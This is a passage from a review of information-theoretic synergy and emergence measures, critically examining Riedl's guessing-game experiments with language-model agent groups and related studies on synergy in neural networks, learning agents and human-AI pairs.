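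The choice of baseline can reverse a result. With three bins, groups with plain instructions and groups whose agents had personas showed significant pairwise synergy after linear detrending, but not relative to the simulated searchers. Groups whose agents Riedl had also told to think about the other agents showed significant pairwise synergy relative to the simulated searchers, but not after linear detrending.

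Running several null models separately doesn't fully rule out explanations other than coordination. Agents that don't coordinate could still beat both the time-shifted null, because they react to shared feedback, and the within-round shuffle, because they have steady habits. A stricter null would simulate agents that have the real agents' habits, such as a tendency to guess high, and that respond to the feedback independently. Any effect beyond what these simulated agents produce would be better evidence that the real agents adapt to one another.

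### Comparing one group with another

A null model can also help when both groups have genuine synergy and the question is which has more. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show that noise alone can change the balance between synergy and redundancy. In their example, the target is the average of two correlated bell-curve variables plus noise. Their formulas give these values under MMI, in bits:

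| Noise variance | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

The relation between the sources and the target is the same in both rows. Dividing by the total, a common way to normalise, doesn't correct for the noise, because synergy tends to grow faster than the total.

Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one and report how the real system's synergy ranks against theirs. They applied this to brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. For all three drugs, raw synergy and total information were both lower than with a placebo, but synergy ranked higher than with a placebo when compared with random systems of matching total information.

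If one prompt makes a team's behaviour more predictable than another, a higher raw synergy may only mean that there is more information to divide up. Ranking groups against random systems corrects for this, but it doesn't test for interaction, because two isolated agents with steady habits could still rank highly. Liardi and colleagues warn that the random systems have to meaningfully resemble the real one, but nobody has established what a typical uncoordinated team of language-model agents looks like.

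### Reporting rules

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed guidelines for reporting claims of synergy. Four of them deal directly with false positives:

- Use at least two redundancy measures from different families, so that the second is able to disagree with the first.
- State the time lag and report at least one alternative.
- Compare the score with a matched null model, and say what that model preserves and destroys.
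- Run the same pipeline on simulated gates with known answers: COPY, XOR, AND and UNQ.

UNQ is another name for the two-bit copy, and Riedl and Rosas include it because MMI and BROJA give different values for it. A pipeline that reports 1 bit of synergy for UNQ will also report it for isolated agents. Comparing I_min with MMI, as the guessing-game study does, wouldn't reveal this, because both give 1 bit. Simulating the gates with the same bins, pseudo-counts and small number of rounds as the real experiment would also show how far the estimates fall from the known values.

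In their guidelines, Riedl and Rosas also ask researchers to report the number of observations relative to the number of possible states, the bias correction, and the total information alongside Ψ. They warn that if the agents' separate terms are close to zero, a positive Ψ reflects the macro variable and not synergy. They present the full list as questions that researchers should be able to answer about a claim, and allow departures from it if researchers explain why.

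Free software covers most of these steps, including dit and IDTxl for decomposition, BROJA_2PID for BROJA, HOI and THOI for O-information, and code from Lorenz and colleagues for bias correction.

Agents that don't interact could still pass some of the tests. Two agents that each repeat their own bits score the same at every lag, so changing the lag doesn't show that they are isolated. A second redundancy measure shows that their emergence capacity is false, but it doesn't change the Ψ of their sum. Detecting their isolation when using Ψ would require a null model that preserves each agent's habits or an experiment that changes one agent's behaviour.

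## The guessing-game experiments with language-model agents

Riedl's guessing-game study came out in October 2025 and appeared the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. Riedl applies the decomposition version of causal emergence to groups of ten language-model agents that can't communicate, to test whether the groups carry information about their future that no single agent carries, and whether the wording of the prompt changes this.

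### Why identical guesses fail

In each round, every agent submits a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Binary search, or guessing the midpoint each time, works well for someone looking for a hidden number alone, but ten agents whose guesses are added together can get stuck if they all use it. Riedl gives the example of a target of 55. The agents all start with 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. Guesses of 12 and then 6 are still too high, and guesses of 3, 4 and 5 are too low. No whole number lies between 5 and 6, so the total swings between 50 and 60 as long as all the agents guess the same number as each other.

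The group wins if five agents guess 5 and five guess 6, but it also wins if nine guess 5 and one guesses 10. The agents therefore can't all guess the same number, but they don't have to adapt to one another, because one lucky guess is enough. In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the group size from 3 to 15 and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0 to 1. Increasing the temperature from 0 to 1 raised the odds of success by about 50%. Each extra agent lowered the odds by about 8%, so the odds were roughly 44% lower for ten agents than for three.

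### How people play the game

The game comes from research on human groups. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, had 106 students play it in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half the games the students heard only "too high" or "too low", and in the other half they also heard by how much.

Small groups solved the game faster than large ones, and all groups improved with practice. In the large groups, some people adjusted their guesses a lot and others hardly at all. Large groups with more of this variation finished sooner, but only four groups had ten or more people. Many members of these groups said afterwards that they had stopped adjusting near the target because they expected someone else to do it.

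Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, suggest that roles form when people choose actions that complement what they expect others to do. One of Riedl's prompts is meant to encourage agents to reason this way.

The 2011 results also suggest that groups can solve the game with much simpler behaviour. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players that each began with a random guess and a random step size, and that took smaller steps only after the feedback changed direction. These players had no beliefs about anyone else, yet they needed 10.29 rounds on average, compared with 10.51 for the students. In every large group of students, at least one person expected the others to overreact and moved the opposite way to compensate, and the groups would have finished sooner without this.

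### Three prompts and 600 groups

For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 1:

- The plain prompt explains the game, lists the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and asks for binary search.
- The persona prompt adds a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. Each group drew ten characters from a pool of 20.
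- The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and also asks the agent to think step by step about what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think.

The theory-of-mind prompt still puts binary search first and lists reasoning about others as a secondary approach. Agents therefore receive instructions both to follow the strategy that gets identical players stuck and to depart from it. No group received the instruction to think about others without also receiving a persona, so the experiment can't isolate that instruction's effect.

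The agents' written reasoning reflects the prompts. One agent with a persona cited its experience corralling cattle. In a theory-of-mind group, one agent chose 6 because others might choose 4 or 5, or 7 or 8. Another agent in that group rounded down to 8 because others might round up. But the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly among the three prompts.

### Measures on triplets and a test for lasting differences

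Riedl calculated the practical criterion, Ψ, with the group's error (its total minus the target) as the macro variable, and the emergence capacity of every pair of agents. Two further measures look at agents in threes. I₃ is the information that three agents' present guesses carry together about the group's next error, V′:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xₖ;V′).

G₃ is how much of this would be lost by keeping only the best pair out of the three:

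G₃ = I₃ − max{I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ;V′), I(Xᵢ,Xₖ;V′), I(Xⱼ,Xₖ;V′)}.

Ten agents form 120 triplets, and the group's score is the median over all of them. The table shows both measures, in bits, for three simple cases where each agent guesses either high or low.

| How the next error depends on the three agents | I₃ | Best pair | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three guess alike and swing together between high and low | 1 | 1 | 0 |
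| The error is high if an odd number of three independent agents guess high | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The error is high if at least two of three independent agents guess high | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A high I₃ therefore means the group's next error is predictable, whether the agents are redundant or synergistic. G₃ is zero if the agents are copies of one another. But the last row gives half a bit even if the three agents never interact and each keeps repeating its own guess, because summing the guesses is enough to make the third agent informative.

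With exact probabilities, G₃ can't be negative, since adding a third agent never reduces the information two agents provide. A short record also biases the estimate upwards. With two bins and 20 transitions between rounds, the usual formula for sampling error gives 0.25 bits of false information for a triplet and 0.11 for a pair. G₃ could then be around 0.1 bits for agents that guess at random, so it needs a null model as much as the other scores do.

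To test whether agents settle into lasting roles, Riedl fitted three statistical models to each group's guesses, measured as deviations from an equal share of the target. The first allows only for shifts between rounds that affect every agent. The second also gives each agent its own average, so that some can consistently guess higher than others. The third also lets each agent's guesses drift at their own rate. Likelihood-ratio tests check whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. Riedl counts a group as differentiated if either test gives a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if there were no real effect.

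This test doesn't use bins or entropies, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of the information measures. More GPT-4.1 groups were differentiated with personas than without, and the share was highest with the theory-of-mind prompt. However, the test doesn't show whether the differences help, because ten agents with different fixed habits would pass it even if their guesses never came near the target.

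Riedl found no evidence that the particular personas a group drew, or their overall diversity as rated by another language model, predicted success, synergy or redundancy. Riedl concludes that having a persona gives agents a basis for differing from one another, whatever the persona is.

### Few significant groups and a highly significant total

About 3.5% of the groups, or roughly 21 of 600, passed the practical criterion individually at the 5% level. If no group had any emergence, about 30 should have passed by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

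Both results can be true because Fisher's method, which Riedl used to combine the p-values, doesn't count how many fall below 0.05. It adds up their logarithms:

F = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If there is no effect in any group, F averages twice the number of groups, or 1,200 here, with a standard deviation of about 49. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant on its own, but F would be 1,931, about 15 standard deviations above that average. A weak tendency shared by most groups can produce a highly significant combined result.

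The published scores fit this explanation. In at least three quarters of the groups, Ψ on the raw data was 0.1 bits or more above the median Ψ of the group's shuffled versions. After Riedl removed linear trends, the typical margin fell to 0.07 bits.

A few extreme p-values could also have contributed. Each p-value comes from comparing the real score with 200 shuffled ones. If no shuffled score is as high as the real one, the p-value should be about 1/201. Recording it as 0 makes its logarithm infinite, so a single such group reduces the combined p-value to zero. A histogram of the 600 p-values would show how much each explanation matters.

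The combined result depends little on how many groups are individually significant. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, about 3.3% of groups were significant individually, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but their combined p-value was 1.

Combining so many groups makes the test sensitive to even small mismatches between the real agents and the null model. If shuffling destroys steady habits or joint reactions to feedback, most groups will score slightly higher than their shuffled versions for that reason alone. The combined result is strong evidence that the real records differ from the shuffled ones, but much weaker evidence of coordination.

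Scoring higher than the shuffled records also doesn't show that Ψ was above zero, which the criterion requires. With two bins, the group's error has at most 1 bit of entropy, so Ψ can't exceed 1 bit. The highest corrected score was 4.88 bits, which is possible only if the median shuffled score in that group was below −3.8 bits. Most of that corrected score therefore came from subtracting the negative shuffled score.

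### Which prompt produced the most synergy

Emergence capacity gave more positive results for individual groups, but the fewest of these came from the theory-of-mind prompt. The first two rows of the table give the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy. The other rows give one-sided p-values for whether each prompt's corrected scores tend to be above zero.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
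|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence capacity, I_min | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity, MMI with Miller–Madow correction | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Ψ, two bins, straight-line trends removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity, three bins, straight-line trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity, three bins, compared with simulated searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

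The results in the last two rows conflict. Riedl puts more weight on the stricter comparison with simulated searchers, which only the theory-of-mind groups pass. He attributes those groups' p-value of 0.991 in the row above to sparse data and low statistical power.

Low power doesn't fully explain the p-value of 0.991. A test with too little data should give p-values anywhere between 0 and 1, but 0.991 on a one-sided test means that the scores were mostly below those of the shuffled records, as does the plain groups' 0.999 in the last row. Something in the data or the correction lowers these scores, and it affects different prompts under different baselines.

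The simulated searchers are also an easy baseline to beat. They all make the same guess, so a group could differ from them just by having varied members. Roberts and Goldstone's simulated players would be a harder test, because they vary in their first guesses and step sizes, react to the feedback independently, and solve the game about as fast as people do. If theory-of-mind groups had more synergy than those players, that would be much better evidence that the agents adapt to one another.

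Limiting the analysis to early rounds also changes which results are significant. Over the first 15 rounds, Ψ was significant overall and under the plain and theory-of-mind prompts, but only marginally significant with personas. Over the first ten, it was significant only under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.028).

The theory-of-mind prompt had its clearest effect on I₃, which was significantly higher than under either of the other prompts (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). G₃ was somewhat lower than with the plain prompt (p = 0.036) and no different from its level with the persona prompt. Three agents' guesses therefore carried more information about the group's next error, but the added information didn't require all three agents. Riedl interprets this as alignment, meaning that the agents' knowledge of the shared goal overlaps more while their roles stay distinct.

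A less flattering explanation is that the agents swing together more often between too high and too low. Agents that do this have a high I₃ and a G₃ of zero, as in the first row of the triplet table. Their emergence capacity is also zero, because each agent's guess already predicts both agents' next guesses. More swinging in lockstep would therefore produce all three results: higher I₃, no gain in G₃, and fewer groups with significant emergence capacity. It would also be compatible with lasting differences between agents, since one could alternate between 3 and 4 while another alternates between 7 and 8.

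In Llama 3.1 8B groups, I₃ was significant far more often than in GPT-4.1 groups (15.8% against 2%) and G₃ far less often (2.6% against 20%). Riedl attributes this pattern to oscillation with little complementarity. It's unclear why a similar shift should count as goal-directed coordination in GPT-4.1, especially as the theory-of-mind groups didn't succeed significantly more often. Counting how often the feedback flipped from "too high" to "too low" under each prompt would help settle the question.

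### Synergy and success

Relating synergy to success is difficult because a group stops playing once it wins. Groups that fail play longer, so they have more time to develop synergy and produce more data for detecting it. Simply comparing successful and failed groups could make synergy look harmful. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds, and used statistical weights to adjust for the groups that had already finished.

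The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, although neither did by itself. The interaction had a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014) in a regression that also included the prompt and the difficulty of the target. Since e^0.24 is about 1.27, each one-unit increase in redundancy raises the odds ratio for synergy by about 27%, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents do better when they work toward the same goal and also contribute different things.

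Ten rounds contain only nine transitions, so for a pair of agents with two bins each, the expected sampling error in their total information is about 0.72 bits. Subtracting the median of 2,000 shuffled scores removes much of the average error but leaves a lot of scatter. This scatter makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it's not a good explanation for the interaction, because random scatter tends to weaken a real association.

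Riedl also used causal mediation analysis to test whether the theory-of-mind prompt improves results by increasing synergy. The estimated indirect effect was a gain of 3.4 percentage points in success, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 7 and a p-value of 0.053. The paper describes this effect as marginal in the main text but as significant in the appendix.

Two things limit what this result shows. The prompt had no significant overall effect on success, and fewer groups given the prompt showed significant emergence capacity, at least over full games. The analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both synergy and success once the controls are in place. Riedl could randomly assign the prompts but not synergy, so an agent's readiness to try unusual guesses, for example, might affect both synergy and success.

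### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The combined tests pool all three prompts, and the other p-values come from one-sided tests of the corrected scores.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success: persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
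| Success: theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Differentiated groups: plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
| Differentiated groups: persona | 92% | 77% | 77% | 94% |
| Differentiated groups: theory of mind | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| Emergence capacity: plain | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.006 | < 0.001 |
| Emergence capacity: persona | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.193 | < 0.001 |
| Emergence capacity: theory of mind | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.003 | < 0.001 |
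| Ψ: plain | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.215 | 0.052 |
| Ψ: persona | 0.233 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Ψ: theory of mind | 0.068 | 0.006 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Ψ, combined test | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | < 0.001 |
| I₃, combined test | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| G₃, combined test | 1.000 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Personas seem to have helped more than the theory-of-mind instruction to think about other agents. Personas raised Gemini's success rate by 15 points and Qwen3's by 20, both larger increases than chance would usually produce with 100 groups. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas raised success by 2 points for Llama 70B and lowered it for the other three models. For Llama 8B, theory-of-mind groups did significantly worse than plain ones. Riedl suggests the model is too weak to reason usefully about other agents.

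The Llama 8B results also show that differentiation between agents doesn't guarantee good performance. With the plain prompt, 86% of Llama 8B groups had lasting differences between agents, compared with 64% of Gemini groups, but the Llama groups won about a fifth as often.

The two emergence tests often give conflicting results for the same groups. For Gemini with personas, Ψ is clearly significant and emergence capacity isn't, while the reverse is true with the plain prompt. Some disagreement is expected because the tests use different targets and emergence capacity is computed only for pairs. No prompt does better than the others on both tests across all four models.

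Unlike the other models, Qwen3 often couldn't finish its long chains of reasoning. Once the feedback stopped making sense as a binary search, some agents kept rereading the instructions, because 8 was too low, 9 was too high, and no whole number lies between them. They had missed that the others' guesses could have changed. Some agents alternated between guessing the midpoint and adjusting to the group, while others tried to work out what everyone else was doing, which they had no way to find out. Many recognised that the group was oscillating but still couldn't settle on a number. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

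Riedl reduced the looping by adding a line to Qwen3's prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating it more than once. This line may have produced part of Qwen3's evidence of emergence capacity, because two isolated agents that tend to repeat themselves have positive emergence capacity under I_min and MMI, and shuffling blocks of rounds doesn't fully remove it. Qwen3 was the only model with an instruction to repeat guesses, and it had by far the strongest evidence, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ under all three prompts. The line may also have helped the groups win.

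### Later summaries of the results

Some later descriptions of the study present the theory-of-mind prompt more favourably than the data support. Riedl's project page describes both Ψ and emergence capacity as significantly elevated under that prompt. In the paper, however, the prompt has the weakest evidence for Ψ in the main analysis and the lowest share of groups with significant emergence capacity.

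In their later paper, Riedl and Rosas write that theory-of-mind prompting shifts groups towards "synergy dominance", as part of a broader conjecture that reasoning about others pushes language models, agent teams and human–AI pairs towards synergy. Their main evidence for the prompt's effect is "total stability", which is I₃ divided by the entropy of the group's error. It was close to zero under the plain and persona prompts and sharply higher with theory of mind (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). But total stability measures how predictable the group is, and redundancy raises it just as much as synergy does. Together with the G₃ result, the increase is most naturally read as a shift towards redundancy, which is also closer to Riedl's account in the original paper.

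The claim of a shift towards synergy has some support from the three-bin comparison with simulated searchers (p = 0.025) and from Ψ in the first ten rounds (p = 0.028). Both results are modest and come from among many tests, several of which favour the other prompts. Riedl and Rosas name MMI as the redundancy function, although the main analysis used I_min. The choice of function doesn't account for the weak support, since the theory-of-mind prompt has the lowest share of significant groups with either one.

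### An independent test of the same game

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared four language models with the student groups from 2011. They used the original group sizes and targets, and each group played ten games in a row. They studied how agents adjusted their guesses but did not calculate synergy, so their results test Riedl's account of the behaviour but not the information measures.

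The table gives the average number of rounds to a solution, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. For the models, it shows the range across four models that reasoned step by step before each guess.

| Feedback | Group size | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and amount | 2–3 | 4.34 | 5.02–10.34 |
| Direction and amount | 4–7 | 8.72 | 8.08–14.64 |
| Direction and amount | 10–17 | 11.05 | 12.00–15.00 |
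| Direction only | 2–3 | 9.29 | 6.65–8.09 |
| Direction only | 4–7 | 10.84 | 7.60–11.60 |
| Direction only | 10–17 | 12.85 | 12.60–14.60 |

The students had a clear advantage when the feedback included the amount, because the models tended to overreact to it. When the feedback gave only the direction, as in Riedl's version, the best models did as well as the students or better. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because Roberts and Goldstone's paper gives lower averages for the students in direction-only games (6.78 rounds for small groups, for example). The students also improved from game to game, while the models mostly didn't.

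Maini and colleagues also tried a prompt that resembles Riedl's theory-of-mind instruction. They asked agents to develop a consistent role, distinct from the others', and to react less if the rest of the group seemed to be overreacting. The prompt had no systematic benefit. In five of six comparisons, groups took longer with the prompt than without it, even though they also received the group's total in each round.

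This is weak evidence against the idea that asking for roles reliably improves coordination, because the test covered only groups of two or three. In the student data, variation between members was associated with faster solutions only in large groups, so a prompt about roles would have the best chance of helping in groups of ten, like Riedl's.

Mixing different models in one group didn't help either, although it made the guesses more varied. Maini and colleagues conclude that variety helps only if agents use their differences adaptively.

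Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and agents that couldn't send messages, so their results may not apply to current models or to teams whose agents can communicate.

The models differed most from the students in how often they changed their guesses. In games where the feedback included the amount, 19% of the students in large groups kept the same guess for an entire game, which left the others with fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No language-model agent did this. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, its chance of keeping its guess rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups often did best with versions of the model from the middle of training, which sometimes kept their guesses and sometimes changed them.

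Keeping a guess fixed may help a group win, but it lowers the group's measured synergy. An agent whose guess never changes has zero entropy, so no pair that includes it can have synergy. If three of ten agents never change their guesses, 24 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them, so the group's median emergence capacity is zero however well the other seven coordinate.

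## Synergy and performance in neural networks, learning agents and human-AI pairs

The guessing game's records were too short to settle whether synergy is linked to success. Neural networks provide much better data because researchers can record every unit at every step, switch units off, and retrain the same network under different conditions. Several studies have used these advantages to test whether synergy is associated with competence.

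### Synergy inside language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of them, the parts were attention heads, which each gather information from earlier tokens to help produce the next one. In the DeepSeek model, the parts were "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses only a few at a time.

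The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 short prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to a poem about a desert. For every token, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output as a single number. They applied the 16-piece integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. Their synergy score is the piece that is synergistic both now and later, and their redundancy score is the piece that is redundant at both times. They ranked the heads on each score and subtracted one rank from the other.

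Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout training, this pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually, so it comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

The researchers then intervened on the heads (or experts) in four ways:

| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
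|---|---|---|
| Switch off heads, most synergistic first | Random order | Larger change in the model's next-token probabilities |
| Add noise to the most synergistic 25% | Random heads, redundant heads | Largest drop on MATH, a set of competition problems |
| Reinforcement learning on the most synergistic half only | Random half, redundant half | Higher MATH accuracy |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same halves | Same | No significant difference |

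Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the two training experiments, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, showed no difference. They suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning encourages memorising.

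These experiments are good evidence that the high-ranking heads matter, but weaker evidence that synergy is the reason. Those heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the damage might come from disrupting the middle layers, whichever heads are involved. Choosing the random heads from the same layers would test this.

Riedl and Rosas write that removing synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks. But the study measured accuracy only on MATH, so it doesn't show that performance on simple tasks falls less.

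The synergy score can also produce the false positive seen with isolated agents. The paper defines redundancy with I_min, although Riedl and Rosas say that it used minimum mutual information (MMI). Both measures have this weakness. If two isolated agents each repeat their own random bit, solving the 16 equations under MMI gives 2 bits of synergy that persists over time, offset by negative values in other pieces. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its activity is steady and largely unrelated to that of other heads.

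### Predicting how well a learning agent will do

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) tested whether emergence inside a reinforcement-learning agent early in training predicts the agent's final reward. The agents were small neural networks that each learned a single task by trial and error. For each of six tasks, Pigozzi and Levin trained every combination of two network designs and two learning algorithms ten times, giving 40 runs of a million steps each.

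One study measured the decomposition-based version of causal emergence in a layer of 64 neurons. The researchers couldn't decompose 64 parts, so they split the layer into two groups, averaged the activity in each, and calculated the emergence capacity of the two averages. This method misses any synergy that averaging removes, such as the parity of several neurons.

The table shows how closely changes in emergence over training matched the direction associated with higher reward. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite.

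| Task | What the agent has to do | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole upright | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | Land close to a pad | 1.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Walk on two legs in two dimensions | 0.86 |
| Walker2D | Walk with a two-legged body of seven parts | 0.35 |
| Ant | Control a four-legged body of nine parts | 0.49 |
| Crafter | Survive and gather resources in a 2D version of Minecraft | −0.95 |

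Crafter, the most complex task, is the clear exception. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that its agents may spend longer exploring. In all six tasks, step-by-step changes in emergence were almost unrelated to reward. Over all of training, standard measures of the same neurons, such as entropy and autocorrelation, aligned with reward about as well as emergence did.

In the prediction test, Pigozzi and Levin used a statistical model to predict the final reward from measurements taken during the first 20% of training. They scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and actual rewards, and they plot these correlations but don't list the values. Emergence predicted the final reward better than the best single standard measure in all six tasks. It did worse than all the standard measures combined in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding emergence to the combined measures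 improved the prediction in three tasks and made no significant difference in the other three.

The standard measures did not include early reward, the obvious baseline. An agent that does well after 200,000 steps will probably do well at the end, so emergence is useful as a predictor only if it adds to what early reward already predicts. The 40 runs for each task also mix two algorithms and two designs. If one algorithm usually earns more reward and also leaves a recognisable pattern in the neurons, the model could predict reward by identifying the algorithm. Testing the prediction within each combination of algorithm and design would rule this out, but each combination has only ten runs.

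Pigozzi and Levin don't claim that emergence causes learning. They plan to test whether changing it changes how well agents learn.

### Evolving networks for emergence

Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*. A reservoir computer is a neural network whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the readout, the weights that turn the neurons' activity into an output. Each network in the study had 100 neurons and had to forecast one of six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of air currents.

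The macro variable V was the forecast, and the practical criterion, Ψ, compared the information V carried about its own next value with the information the neurons separately provided about that value. The researchers evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, each time keeping and varying the settings that worked best. Ψ rose when they selected for accurate forecasts, and forecasts became more accurate when they selected for high Ψ, apart from occasional spikes in error.

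The researchers also tried 4,000 random settings on each task. On all six tasks, more than 80% of the typical network's forecasts with positive Ψ were successful. However, successful forecasts usually had positive Ψ on only four of the six. The 80% figure may be too high, because the researchers left out the networks that never succeeded or never had positive Ψ, about 10% of the sample. A network that often had positive Ψ but never forecast well would lower the figure.

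In another experiment, shuffling the readout weights of a trained network sharply reduced both accuracy and Ψ. In networks evolved for high Ψ, Ψ was nearly always positive with the trained readout and never positive with the shuffled one. Ψ therefore depends on how the readout combines the neurons as well as on the neurons themselves.

Selecting for Ψ is an intervention, but it changes settings that affect many other things. Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden variable could improve both Ψ and accuracy, and that nobody can change a network's emergence without changing something else. One candidate for the hidden variable is how similarly the neurons behave. Ψ subtracts the information each neuron carries individually, so it rises when neurons become less alike, and a varied set of neurons also gives the readout more varied signals to use.

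Selecting for emergence helped networks do well on unfamiliar tasks in some cases but not in others. Tolle and colleagues conclude that good performance needs a balance between synergy and redundancy, because highly synergistic networks can become unstable.

Some tasks may mainly require redundancy. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) proposes increasing redundancy to train networks that store patterns and recall them from incomplete cues.

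### Synergy before delayed generalisation

Neural networks sometimes memorise their training examples long before they suddenly start to get new examples right, a pattern called "grokking". *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) tracks O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates, as a small network learns to add numbers modulo 97 (so that 96 + 2 gives 1).

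The study sorted the network's 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters, calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters, and recorded the most synergistic and most redundant values. Training went through several phases. Redundancy was high at first, then fell as synergy rose. In the last phase, synergy fell and redundancy rose again as accuracy on new examples improved.

Networks that later generalised had a small early peak in synergy. Networks trained with a very strong penalty on large weights had lower synergy and never generalised. The study compared a few training settings, with five networks for each, so the peak may only reflect which setting a network had. Clauw and colleagues say more models and statistical tests are needed.

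They also trained the most synergistic group of neurons by itself. With a moderate penalty on large weights, it generalised sooner than the full network. But in the networks where synergy had risen most clearly, the remaining neurons didn't do much worse, which weakens the case that synergy was responsible.

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) reported a different pattern in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*. They trained models borrowed from quantum physics to sort images into three classes, and measured the O-information of the three output scores. For pictures of clothing, the O-information jumped from negative to positive as the model began to generalise. For satellite images of crops, the model overfitted (it did much better on its training images than on new ones) and the O-information stayed negative.

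Generalisation was only partial even for clothing, with about 90% accuracy on new pictures of sneakers and under 10% on bags. Both models, including the one that overfitted, also had a small peak just before the main transition, so such a peak doesn't reliably predict success.

The two studies measured different parts of their networks. Three scores that describe the same picture may become redundant once a model is confident, whatever its hidden neurons do. Still, redundancy rose in both studies as accuracy on new examples improved. Riedl and Rosas instead predict an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy when a model generalises. They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but in that study synergy rose before generalisation and fell during it.

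### Human-AI pairs

A person working with an AI system is more like a team of agents, because the two are separate and communicate in ordinary language. Researchers usually call such a pair synergistic if it outperforms both the person and the AI alone, which can be hard to achieve. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combining human and AI judgments on 1,886 items gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given only 77.8%.

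*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites earlier proofs that a rule for combining answers generally can't produce such a gain if it uses only each side's overall accuracy. The rule must also account for which side to trust in a particular case.

People who can talk to the AI can do more than choose between two finished answers. In *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 conversations about 396 test questions, the AI's accuracy alone didn't predict the accuracy of people using it.

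Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. Access to GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, and access to the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. These gains are relative to people working alone, so they don't show that the pairs did better than the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann also used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. They found that the ability to answer questions alone and the ability to answer them with AI were distinct traits.

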